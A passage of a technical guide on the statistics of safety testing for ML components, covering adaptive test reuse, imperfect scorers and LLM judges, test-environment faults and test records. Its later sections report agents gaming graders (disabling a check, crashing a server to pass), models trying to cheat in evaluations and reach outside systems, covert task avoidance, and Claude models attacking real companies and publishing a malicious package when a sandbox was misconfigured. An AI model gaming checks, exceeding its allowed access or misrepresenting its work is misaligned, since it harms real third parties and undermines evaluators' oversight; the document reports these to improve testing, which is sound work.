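To keep the overall chance of a wrong pass at 5%, the testers can divide that 5% among the candidates, as GS and colleagues did among their nine noise settings. For a limit of 0.01 on the failure probability, a single candidate needs 299 tests without a failure. Each candidate needs 528 if there are ten, 757 if there are 100 and 986 if there are 1,000. The division remains valid if all the candidates take the same tests, but it is often stricter than necessary, because candidates that fail on the same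 inputs pass or fail together, which makes a wrong pass among them less likely.

The count has to include every candidate that was run on the final test, not only the one that passed. Candidates that developers rejected using internal test data do not count, but picking the candidate with the best internal score makes that score too optimistic. If ten detectors each have a true miss rate of 1% and each is tested on 1,000 internal approaches to signs, the best of them will miss about 5.5 signs on average. The developers would estimate its miss rate at 0.55%, but it would still miss 1% of signs on new approaches. This is why AMLAS requires verification data in addition to internal test data.

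### When each candidate depends on the last result

Developers usually test one candidate, look at the result and change something, rather than listing ten candidates in advance. With enough rounds, they can fit a component to a test set without training on it.

Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). In one of their experiments, an analyst had 10,000 training records, 10,000 test records and 10,000 possible inputs. The labels were coin tosses, so every classifier's true accuracy was 50%. Among the inputs whose correlation with the label had the same sign in the training and test data, the analyst kept the 500 that looked most useful in the training data. The resulting classifier scored about 63% on the test set.

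Evidence from real benchmarks is less alarming. Researchers had tuned image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for almost a decade when *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) reported results on a new test set collected by the original procedure. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images. If overfitting to the old test set had caused the drop, the newest and most heavily tuned models should have improved on earlier models by less on the new images than on the old ones. They improved by slightly more, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were somewhat harder.

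In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop in accuracy on the new test set to how its images were selected. The new set was supposed to match the old one in how often people agreed with an image's label, but noise in those measurements let in images that people found harder. After a correction for this, only about 3.6 percentage points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

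A tester whose component does worse on fresh data can make the same comparison. If older versions that nobody tuned on the old tests do worse by as much, the new sample is probably harder. If only the tuned versions do worse, they have probably overfitted to the old tests. The ImageNet result gives no reassurance about rare failures, however, because it concerns average accuracy over thousands of images. The result of a safety test may depend on a single miss, which a developer can remove by training on one image.

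### Limiting what the developers learn

The simplest protection is a sequestered test set. Someone outside the development team keeps the data, runs each submitted component and returns only "pass" or "fail". The number of submissions is fixed in advance. Suppose developers may submit up to ten versions and stop at the first pass. Until then, all they can learn from the test data is that every earlier version failed. The ten versions can therefore be treated as ten candidates listed beforehand, and 528 tests without a failure are enough for a limit of 0.01.

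Returning a score undermines this. If the developers learn how many tests each version failed, the second version can depend on the first score, the third on the first two, and so on. A guarantee that covers every possible history of ten submissions requires about 8,400 tests without a failure. Few developers would exploit the scores so thoroughly, but the guarantee has to hold even if they do. If they also learn which inputs failed, no number of tests is enough by this argument, because the next version could have memorised the right answers.

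*The Generic Holdout* (2018) likewise proposes a method that releases only yes-or-no answers. Blum and Hardt devised a leaderboard for competitions, which need to publish scores. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) describes this leaderboard as a specialised way of reusing test data. The leaderboard displays a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, so most submissions reveal very little about the test data.

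Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, called Thresholdout, allows many more questions. Developers have full access to the training data but can reach the test data only through the algorithm. When they ask for a model's accuracy, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It calculates the accuracy on the training data and on the test data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds some random noise, it returns the training figure. The developers learn only that the model has not overfitted by much.
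3. If they differ by more, it returns the test figure with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget is used up, it stops answering.

The noise limits each test item's influence on an answer, so developers cannot fit a model to particular items. In the experiment with coin-toss labels, the algorithm kept the reported accuracy close to the true 50%. *The Generic Holdout* points out that the number of overfitted models the algorithm can handle grows only with the square of the number of test items. The threshold is a bigger obstacle for safety limits. If it is 0.04, the algorithm reports the training figure for a component with a failure rate of 0.1% in training and 3% in testing. Thresholdout is therefore better suited to guiding development than to the final test of a low failure rate.

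### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Developers often need data to set a threshold, and *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) lets them use the same data to support a safety claim. It does this by testing each candidate threshold. For example, a detector might hand over to a cautious fallback when its confidence is low. A stricter threshold causes fewer failures but more handovers. The developers list ten thresholds and run the detector once on 1,000 independent approaches that they have not used before. For each threshold, they calculate how likely it is that a detector whose failure rate was exactly at the limit of 0.01 would have had so few failures.

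If the developers divide the 5% error probability equally among the ten thresholds, a threshold passes with at most two failures. They can instead fix the order of testing in advance, from the strictest threshold to the loosest, and stop at the first one that does not pass. Each threshold is then tested at the full 5% and passes with up to four failures. The procedure can accept a threshold over the limit only if it passes the first such threshold in the list, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. So with 95% confidence, every accepted threshold is within the limit, and the developers may choose whichever causes the fewest handovers.

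The testers who raised their threshold from 0.80 to 0.83 could have used the same 299 drives in this way. The strictest threshold on their list would have had to produce no failures, and they would have had to stop before the first threshold that produced a wrong box. The method is valid only if no thresholds are added to the list after looking at the errors and the data come from the conditions of use.

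### After a failure

After a failure in the final test, engineers need to see the failed input to repair the fault. Paterson and colleagues expect verification results to lead to new data and a better model. But once developers have seen a test input, it becomes part of their development data, so repairing the fault conflicts with keeping the test data separate.

Suppose a detector misses 2% of signs and fails on six of 299 test approaches. The developers add the six to the training data, retrain, and repeat the same tests. If the network has learned those six cases and nothing else, it now passes all 299, and an analyst who ignores the history would report a failure rate below 1%. The true rate is still almost 2%, and the detector would pass all of 299 new approaches only about once in 400 attempts.

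Repeating the tests still shows whether the repair worked on the six inputs that prompted it. If the developers have not seen the other 293 inputs, they also show whether retraining broke something that used to work. If all 293 still pass, then with 95% confidence the new version fails on at most about 1% of the inputs that the old one handled correctly. Neither result shows how many other faults of the original kind remain.

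Each new version needs new tests, and planning for them in advance takes less effort than improvising. A team that allows itself three attempts can set aside three blocks of verification data and open one at a time. Dividing the error probability by three gives 408 approaches per block, or 1,224 in total. After a failure, the developers may examine everything in the opened block, and the next version is tested on a block that nobody has seen. If data are too scarce for this, the verification team can withhold the failed inputs and report only the condition, such as half-hidden signs in fog, so that the developers collect their own examples. This reveals less than the images would but more than a bare "fail", so the old tests for that condition are no longer fully independent evidence.

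### Fixing the plan in advance

People who keep the test data secret can still bias the result after seeing it, most easily by excluding a failure. Suppose a detector whose failure rate is exactly at the limit of 0.01 fails once in 299 tests, and the testers decide that the lens was dirty and the drive should not count. If they can always find a reason to exclude one failure, such a detector passes 20% of the time instead of 5%. With two exclusions, it passes 42% of the time. The reasons may be honest, but excluding drives for a dirty lens still biases the result if testers only check the lens after a failure.

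A plan written before the test should therefore settle:

- the limit, the confidence level and the conditions of use to which the claim applies;
- the independent unit, such as a drive, and how the testers will select units;
- the grounds for excluding a test, which someone should apply to passes and failures alike without knowing the result;
- the analysis, including what counts as a failure, any weights and the formula for the bound;
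- the stopping rule, the number of versions that may take the test, and what happens after a failure.

How researchers select tasks before the main test matters as much as what they exclude afterwards. Liang and colleagues first ran a pilot on three tasks, chosen because the models had failed them or had room for repair, and feedback from tests appeared to help a great deal. In the main study, they used all 11 suitable tasks without looking at the models' earlier results. Feedback was used in only 21 of 110 runs and turned four failures into successes. The researchers left the pilot out of their main results.

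Unforeseen events, such as a crashed server or a mislabelled recording, can also disrupt a plan. Opoku and Banahene registered their audit in advance, declared two additional runs before starting them, and stated, for every analysis in the paper, what they had fixed before seeing its results. A safety team can do the same by giving a dated copy of its plan to someone outside the project and reporting each departure alongside the result the original plan would have given.

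## Errors in the test setup and in scoring

Fixing the plan in advance prevents people from choosing a favourable result, but it does not protect against a scorer that overlooks failures or a test environment that differs from its description. Both kinds of error look like ordinary passes and failures to the analyst.

### How an imperfect scorer changes the result

Let p be the component's true failure rate, s the probability that the scorer detects a failure, and f the probability that it raises a false alarm on a correct result. The share of tests scored as failures is then, on average,

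observed rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Missed failures make a component look safer than it is. Suppose the failure rate limit is 0.01, and the scorer detects 80% of failures and never raises a false alarm. A component at the limit then has an observed failure rate of 0.008, so the testers must use that figure in the zero-failure rule. They need ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.992, or 373 tests, instead of 299. If the scorer detects only half of the failures, they need 598.

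False alarms make a component look worse than it is, and they matter most when failures are rare. If a detector misses one sign in 1,000 and the scorer has a false-alarm rate of 1%, the observed failure rate is about 1.1%, and more than 90% of the recorded failures are false alarms. With this scorer, even a perfect component would pass the 299-test plan only 5% of the time. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that the relative error from false alarms is proportional to f ÷ p, the false-alarm rate divided by the true failure rate, so it grows as the component improves.

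Solving the equation for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

p = (observed rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

The correction needs a scorer that flags failures (at rate s) much more often than correct results (at rate f). *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when s is barely larger than f, because dividing by the small difference between them magnifies every error in the other figures.

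Both s and f are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that allows for this. Apart from small-sample adjustments, it rests on

variance of p = (variance of observed rate + p² × variance of s + (1 − p)² × variance of f) ÷ (s − f)²

When p is small, uncertainty about s hardly affects the estimate, but uncertainty about f carries over to it almost in full. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on safeguarding language models that take audio input, provides realistic values. People labelled 500 answers without knowing which model had given them or how a judge model had labelled them. The judge missed 3 of the 186 unsafe answers and flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, so s is about 98% and f about 14%. If a model gave unsafe answers 1% of the time, this judge would flag about 14.5% of its answers. The correction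 would bring the estimate back to 1%, but even after a million tests the 95% interval would extend from 0 to about 5.5%, because f was estimated from only 314 answers.

### Measuring the scorer on known failures

To estimate s, the probability that the scorer detects a failure, testers need failures that someone has confirmed without relying on the scorer. A component nearly ready for release produces few of them. If the scorer detects all of ten known failures, the 95% lower bound on s is 0.05^(1/10), or 74%. The final claim also has to allow for the chance that this bound is wrong. If the testers split the 5% error probability equally between the scorer and the component, the bound on s falls to 69%, and they need 532 tests without a recorded failure to show that the component's failure probability is at most 0.01. If the scorer detects all of 59 known failures instead, they need 391 tests.

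Even a large test may produce few failures. In the stop-sign example of Kläs and colleagues, the component fails on about 200 of 100,000 images. They use these failures to measure how often a monitor in the car would detect that the component is wrong. The monitor detects 85 of the 200, or 42.5%, but at their confidence level of 99.99%, the data support only the claim that it detects at least 30%.

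Testers can add failures from earlier versions, but known failures tend to be easy to notice. A scorer that detects all of them may still miss many subtle failures, and the estimate of s is then too high.

### Wrong labels

For a perception component, the scorer usually compares the output with a label. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used data sets. An algorithm flagged labels that conflicted with the predictions of trained models. Five paid workers then examined each flagged item, except in the two largest sets, where they examined a random sample of the flagged items. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The share was 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 5.8%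 for the ImageNet validation images, and 10% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches; these were the lowest and highest shares and one in between. These are minimum figures because the workers examined only flagged items.

Error rates like these are far above a limit of one in 1,000. Some wrong labels make correct outputs look like failures, and testers can find these by re-examining every recorded failure. Wrong labels are more dangerous when they hide real failures, because the component gives the same wrong answer as the label. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger image classifiers reproduced systematic label errors more than smaller ones did. A sign detector could learn to ignore half-hidden signs if the people who labelled its training data left them out, and it would then pass a test that the same people had labelled.

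Kläs and colleagues assume that every wrong label hides a failure, so they add the share of wrong labels to the bound on the failure rate. If 0.1% of labels are wrong, their component must have fewer than 64 recorded misses in 100,000 images, instead of 149. If 0.2% are wrong, which equals their limit on the failure rate, no test result is good enough. The assumption is pessimistic, but they point out that images that are hard to label are often hard for the component too.

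### Language models as judges

Many developers of language models use another model as the scorer because people cannot read every answer. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined such a scorer in a commercial agent that takes food and drink orders. The automatic pass/fail check reported no failures in a batch of 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them.

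The judge had often detected the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted suspected faults in 125. Of these notes, 114 described faults in the order confirmation or the shopping cart, and the judge filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because its form offered only intent, brand voice and personalisation. The automatic check did not use the judge's scores and responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. For faults of this kind, s and f were both zero, so the correction became 0 ÷ 0 and no statistical method could have recovered the failure rate from the reported figures.

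Judges also make errors when their categories fit. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four safety judges on answers from four open models under five kinds of attack. A fifth judge first selected the answers that looked harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these and considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the four judges did little better than chance on average. This result applies only to answers that the fifth judge had selected, so it is weak evidence about easier cases. It also does not give an overall value for s, because nobody labelled the answers that the fifth judge had not selected.

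One of the attacks, Best-of-N, generates up to 10,000 answers to a request and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful. This selection also picks up the judge's false alarms. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one of 10,000 harmless answers 63% of the time.

A scorer's error rates can also change with the style of the answers. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style made safety judges miss a larger share of harmful answers, by up to 24 percentage points. A drop that large in s, from 95% to 71%, would raise the number of tests needed for a limit of 0.01 from 314 to 421. Testers who measured s on another model's answers would not know that they needed the extra tests.

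Comparisons between two versions are less vulnerable to the judge's errors. If s and f are the same for both versions, the false alarms cancel, and the difference between the observed rates is (s − f) times the true difference. But a new version often writes in a new style, which can change s and f, so an apparent improvement may come from a change in the judge's errors.

Judges can agree often even when their verdicts are unreliable. For example, two judges that each flag 1% of answers at random agree on about 98% of all answers. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore recommends measures that subtract the agreement expected by chance. It also found that judges recognise explicit violence better than unsafe financial advice, so testers should measure s separately for each kind of harm.

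Correcting a judge's errors requires human labels, so Lee and colleagues asked when a corrected judge gives a better estimate than using the same number of labels on a random sample of the test answers. For seven current judge models choosing the better of two chatbot answers, the human labels alone gave the more precise estimate. By their formula, if a component fails 1% of the time, a judge would have to recognize about 99% of failures and about 99% of correct results to improve the estimate. A judge can still be useful as a filter. If people check every answer it flags, they remove the false alarms and have to estimate only the failures it missed.

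### Second opinions and missing outcomes

People miss failures too, and double labelling helps estimate how many. Suppose two people independently examine the same test results and each finds 40 failures, 32 of them in common. The second person found 80% of the first person's failures. If their errors are independent, the second person's 40 failures are also about 80% of the total, so there are about 50 failures, and together they found 48. If both tend to miss the same failures, such as those involving faded signs, the total is higher.

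A third person usually settles the disagreements. They should also see a random sample of the cases where the first two agreed, because mistakes the two share would otherwise go unexamined. Adjudication also removes false alarms. Zhang and colleagues had a second reviewer try to refute each of 147 suspected problems, and 85 remained.

Sometimes nobody can label a result because acting on the component's output removes the evidence of whether it was right. A hospital model warns that a patient will deteriorate, nurses treat the patient, and the patient stays well. The warning looks like a false alarm, although the treatment may have prevented the deterioration. Similarly, a bank that blocks a suspicious payment may never learn whether it was fraudulent, and when a car brakes for a pedestrian, nobody can show that it would otherwise have hit them.

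Running the component in shadow mode avoids this. A bank can also let a small random share of suspicious payments through and weight them to represent all the blocked ones. If letting a case through could injure someone, testers have to simulate the missing outcome, and the result then depends on the simulator.

### Faults in the test environment

Bloomfield and Rushby identify three claims behind a test result, each of which needs its own evidence: the scorer is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the tested software is the actual software.

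A simulator can make the second claim false if it leaves out causes of failure, such as raindrops on the camera lens. Testers can check the simulator much as they would check a scorer, by replaying situations in which the component failed on the road and counting how many of the failures recur. If only half recur, a record without failures in the simulator is much weaker evidence than the same record on the road.

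For agents, the environment includes tools, files and websites. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) searched transcripts, the step-by-step logs of what an agent wrote and did, for four faults: tools that do not work, answers the agent can find in its environment, tasks it can solve by guessing, and unclear instructions about the answer's format. They confirmed problems in five widely used benchmarks.

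A broken tool makes an agent look less capable, but in a safety test it can also make the agent look better behaved, because an agent cannot carry out a harmful request if, for example, its web browser does not start. Refusals, in turn, can be mistaken for inability. Mohl and colleagues cite an audit of 6,390 transcripts by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which found that one model had refused about 30% of its tasks by entering the refusal as its answer. A scorer that checks only for the right answer would record these refusals as failed attempts and understate what the model can do. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) separates three grades of refusal, including one for agents that avoid a task without openly declining it.

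Scoring needs a separate rule for timeouts, because counting them as passes can make the failure rate look too low. Suppose testers send a chatbot 299 harmful requests, of which 60 time out and 239 get harmless answers. If the scorer counts all 299 as passes, the upper bound on the failure rate comes out at 1%, but with only 239 answers it should be at least 1.25%. It may be much higher, because a chatbot tends to write longer answers when it complies than when it refuses, and longer answers time out more often. If all 60 timeouts would have ended in harmful answers, the failure rate in the test would have been 20%.

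### Agents that satisfy the grader

An agent can also get a good score without doing the task. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), searched the centre's old test logs for such cases in 2025 and distinguished two forms. In solution contamination, the agent finds the answer, for example in an online walkthrough. In grader gaming, it exploits a gap between the task and what the automatic scorer checks. In one test CAISI describes, GPT-4o had to crash a server through a particular security flaw. The scorer checked only whether the server still responded, so the model kept sending it random data until the server stopped responding. Another model, which had to fix a bug that made an internal check fail, disabled the check instead.

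Successful cheating appeared in at least 0.3% of the logs on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and 4.8% on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, which tests the use of known software flaws. On SWE-bench Verified, at least 0.1% of logs showed solution contamination and 0.2% grader gaming. Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common. The low rates on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified therefore depended partly on how well the test environments blocked cheating, and might not hold for a more capable model.

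AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for cheating tried to cheat. Asking the models about it was unreliable, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. In one test, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, and set off a security alert.

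How evaluators score cheating attempts can determine the result. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the length of the software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how many hours they would take a skilled person. The estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours when they were excluded, and over 270 hours when they counted as successes. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. A developer who argues that a model is too weak to be dangerous should not simply use the lowest figure, because finding an unplanned way round an obstacle also shows ability.

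### A simulation connected to the internet

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that the setup of some of its tests did not match their description. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden string. The instructions to the Claude models described a simulation without internet access, but the environment, built by an outside partner, was connected to the internet because of a misconfiguration.

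Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes tests in which models affected real systems. One test's fictional company shared its name with a real website, and in four runs Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and took login details and other data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed and ran it. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

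The tests were meant to measure how well the models could attack a simulated network, but these runs cannot show that because the models had left the network. A scorer that checks only for the hidden string would also miss the most important outcome, the harm to real companies. As evidence about behaviour, the runs come from a condition that nobody had planned to test, in which the models were told the network was simulated but saw increasing evidence that it was real. Commands that carry out the task on a simulated server do damage on a real one, so how to interpret them depends partly on which kind of server the model believed it was attacking.

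In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had described the internet as simulated. It revised this view in September, writing that it should not have drawn strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude said. Its researchers had shown the tool outputs from the Mythos 5 run, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions. When the researchers restarted the run from two earlier points and added signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged this more often but acted much as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

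The false instructions are therefore only part of the explanation, but later experiments cannot fully isolate their effect. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. A case that AISI reported in August is easier to interpret in this respect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access when the model took unauthorised actions online.

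### Checking the setup and the scorer

Controls with known outcomes can reveal many faults before a test starts. A correct reference solution should pass, and an agent that does nothing should fail. Running the reference solution would expose an impossible task like the one at AISI. Testers can check that an environment is isolated by trying to reach an outside address from inside it. Anthropic lists validating all internet access paths among the measures that could have prevented its incidents.

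Testers check a scorer by planting confirmed failures, unmarked, among the results and counting how many it detects. While developing their AI scanners, Mohl and colleagues found few clear faults in ordinary transcripts, so they altered tasks to create some. They measured the finished scanners on unaltered transcripts, which avoids the risk that planted faults are easier to spot than natural ones. However, the people who judged those transcripts could see the scanners' findings, which may have led them to overlook faults the scanners had missed. The comparison would be fairer if people gave their verdicts before seeing the scanner's.

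Reading complete transcripts can reveal problems that nobody thought to plant. Mohl and colleagues calculate that if a reader notices a fault 80% of the time, about 75 clean transcripts are enough to rule out, at 95% confidence, that it affects 5% or more of runs. With a scanner that detects the fault half the time, about 120 transcripts are needed. These numbers come from the zero-failure rule, with the fault rate multiplied by the chance of noticing the fault. To rule out cheating in 0.3% or more of runs, a reader who notices 80% of cases would have to read about 1,250 transcripts, which few teams can do by hand.

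CAISI therefore had three language models review each transcript, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. Each reviewer received the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat, with examples, and rated its confidence in each suspected case from 1 to 10. CAISI counted cases with an average rating of at least 5, and people checked the successful ones. The three reviewers can still make the same mistake, particularly if they rely on the agent's own account. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

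A search also has to cover the right transcripts. Anthropic's first review, of about 141,000 runs, missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, because it left out the set of transcripts containing it. A later scan of 481 million transcripts found all four incidents and no others as serious. Finding four out of four shows, at 95% confidence, only that the scan detects at least 47% of such incidents, and its designers already knew what those four looked like.

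Rerunning some of the tests on a second setup, preferably one built by other people, can expose faults that affect every run on the first. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI's setup for SWE-bench Verified allowed internet access, and CAISI learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that theirs did not. If two setups give results that differ by more than chance would explain, the testers have to find the cause before using either result, because averaging a sound result with a faulty one gives a faulty result. If the results agree, both setups may still rely on the same wrong labels.

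## What a test record must keep

When testers discover that a scorer was wrong, they can correct the old results only if they still have the material it scored. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a shared format for evaluation results, compares the official results of public tests of the language model Pythia with results from a rerun. On one reasoning test, the official scores were zero. The official files still contained the model's answers, which were empty, so the zeros came from a fault in how the model was run. With only the scores, nobody could have told an empty answer from a wrong one.

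A test record must start with the raw data from each test, because testers can use it to add some information later. An analyst can watch a video of an approach to a stop sign years afterwards and note that it was raining, but nobody can reconstruct the video from the word "rain".

### The fields of a record

A sufficient record of one approach might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
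| Test and independent unit | Approach 1,204, drive 87 |
| Version and settings | Detector 7.2, threshold 0.80, car's own hardware |
| Full input | Video file, speed, camera settings |
| Conditions | Rain, dusk, sign half hidden |
| Output | Every box and its confidence, frame by frame |
| Correct answer and its basis | Stop sign; from map data, confirmed by two people |
| Result and type of failure | Miss: reported too late to stop |
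| Time | Start and end |
| Fate | Completed; repeats approach 1,203, which crashed |

The settings matter because a score depends on the software around a model as well as on the model. Batzner and colleagues cite two published scores for LLaMA 65B on the same exam, 63.7 and 48.8, from evaluators who used different testing software. Time limits can have as large an effect. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that carry out tasks at a computer's command line, using a harness, the program that connects a model to its tools. GPT 5.4 scored 20 percentage points lower with one harness than with another, and a longer time limit closed the gap.

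Evaluators often leave such settings out. Across the 31 result formats that Batzner and colleagues collected, an average of 23% of records gave the temperature and 27% gave the platform the model ran on. Their own format marks an unknown setting as unknown, because a default value would look like something a tester had checked. If a company runs a model on its own servers, outsiders may not be able to find out its exact version. For one such model, Liang and colleagues kept the raw answers and the date of every request, so others can rescore the answers even if they can't reproduce them.

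Keeping the full input lets analysts later label conditions that nobody thought of during the test. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a US field trial that recorded vehicle data ten times a second together with video. Analysts later labelled the recordings with the road's shape, the lighting and the weather. Without such labels, testers cannot reweight old results when the conditions of use change.

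A test record must show how each correct answer was established, in case that method later proves unreliable. After a safety monitor makes a car brake, for example, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if the car had not braked. Salako and Muhammad's example log marks each correct answer as observed or reconstructed, so testers know which results to reconsider if the simulator used for the reconstructions turns out to be faulty.

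The zero-failure rule requires a complete sequence of tests, and each test's number and time show whether any are missing. A gap in the numbering is often the first sign that someone removed a test. The times also let analysts connect a rise in failures to a software update or a new lens.

### When the type of failure is missing

A test record must keep the type of each failure. Suppose a sign detector fails three times in 773 approaches. If the record shows that all three were false alarms, the 95% upper bound on the rate of missed signs is 0.39%. If it lists them only as failures, testers must allow for all three being misses, and the bound is 1%. Paterson and colleagues set separate requirements for missed signs and false alarms, so a record without failure types could make a detector appear to break either one.

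In this example, a cautious tester loses some precision but stays on the safe side. Salako and Muhammad show that caution can also fail. They consider a driverless car's monitor, which either allows the planned path or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly (a false alarm) or by allowing an unsafe path (a missed danger). They compare an assessor who knows the type of every failure with one who knows only how many failures occurred.

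Both assessors use conservative Bayesian inference, which calculates the lowest confidence compatible with the prior beliefs an assessor can justify. Before the monitor runs, both are 90% confident that its total failure rate is no higher than 1.09 × 10^-10 per classification. They also rule out a probability below 10^-15 for either type of failure. They want 95% confidence in an upper bound on the total rate.

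If the monitor never fails, both assessors need the same number of classifications, because there are no failures whose type could be unknown. Suppose instead that it fails once after 9 × 10^11 classifications without a failure, which had supported a bound of about 1.1 × 10^-10. To regain 95% confidence in that bound, the assessor who does not know the failure's type needs about 9 × 10^9 further classifications without a failure, and the assessor who knows it needs about 10^13. A fleet of 10,000 cars running the monitor ten times a second around the clock would take about a day to reach the first number and more than three years to reach the second.

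The gap arises because the same failure can be strong or weak evidence, depending on what the assessor knows about it. An assessor who knows the failure was a miss has to consider the least favourable possibility. An acceptable monitor's failures might be almost all false alarms, with only one miss in 10^15 classifications, while an unacceptable monitor's failures might be almost all misses. One miss is then about 110,000 times more likely from the unacceptable monitor, and by Salako and Muhammad's formulas the assessor's confidence falls from 95% to about 0.02%.

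The other assessor can compare only total failure rates. A monitor just over the bound fails less than 1% more often than one that just meets the original target, so a failure of unknown type is very weak evidence against the monitor. This assessor's confidence falls only to about 94.96%.

The result is worse if the assessors can justify a lower limit only for the total failure rate and not for each type. An acceptable monitor might then be one that never misses anything. A single miss rules out that possibility and, in the worst case, leaves only unacceptable monitors. The confidence of the assessor who knows the type then falls to zero, and no finite number of successes can restore it. The exact lower limit matters much less than whether there is one. With a limit of 10^-12 instead of 10^-15, the assessor would still need nearly 6 × 10^12 further classifications.

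The assessor whose data lacked failure types used a method designed to be cautious but still reached too optimistic a conclusion. The method guarantees only that no prior compatible with the stated beliefs would give lower confidence from the same data, so more detailed data could still have given lower confidence. For any single prior, the confidence after "one failure" is a weighted average of the confidence after one false alarm and the confidence after one miss. This average cannot be below the lower of the two, so it can hide the case the assessor should worry about.

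Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and reporting the lowest. For two failures of unknown type, the combinations are two false alarms, two misses, and one of each. This restores the guarantee, but it can require more tests. For the bound above, their formulas require about 2.9 × 10^13 classifications in total if both failures might be of the same type, but 1.3 × 10^13 are enough if the record shows one of each.

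Salako and Muhammad chose the target rates for illustration. They also assume that every label is correct and that classifications are independent, although consecutive decisions in one car are only approximately independent. These choices affect the size of the gap, but the averaging problem can arise without them whenever a record merges kinds of failure that have different implications for the component.

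### Crashed, excluded and repeated tests

Suppose testers planned 304 approaches. The detector passed 299 of them, and in the other five the recording computer crashed for unknown reasons. If the testers exclude the five crashes, they have 299 tests without a failure and an upper bound of 1.0%. If they count the crashes as failures, they have five failures in 304 tests and a bound of 3.4%. To meet a limit of 1% with five failures, they would need 1,049 tests.

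The right figure depends on why the computer crashed. Excluding those tests does no harm if the cause was a power cut, which has nothing to do with the detector. But the detector may have overloaded the computer in crowded scenes, where it is also most likely to miss a sign. A detector that fails on 1.6% of approaches, and crashes the computer each time, would produce about five crashes in 304 tests and no recorded failures. If the record lists only the 299 completed approaches, readers won't know there were crashes to investigate.

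The record must therefore start from the list of planned tests. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) checks every summary against a list of 1,080 assigned runs. It separates runs that the agent failed, runs that the infrastructure interrupted and runs that never started. If a run still has no score after a repeat, the benchmark reports two results, one counting the run as a failure and the other counting it as a success.

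Other benchmarks each use a single rule, and these rules conflict. *InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that repair computer networks, repeats a run if the environment breaks before the agent begins. Once the agent has begun, the attempt counts. It scores zero if the agent damages the environment so badly that the scorer cannot run, because otherwise an agent could get another try by breaking the environment. *Async-RBench* (2026) never counts a missing score as zero, but it repeats a run only for a documented infrastructure fault, never for a low score.

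InfraBench's rule counts an unexplained loss as a failure, which is cautious when testing a component that must work. But when the claim is that a model is too weak to carry out a cyberattack, the same rule can make the model look safer than it is. The cautious choice in that case is to count every unscored attempt as a successful attack.

Even when most runs are completed, too many can be missing to check a strict failure limit. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports scores for 2,062 of 2,073 planned runs in its additional experiments, or 99.47%. That is plenty for comparing agents, but the missing 0.53% is more than five times a failure limit of one in 1,000.

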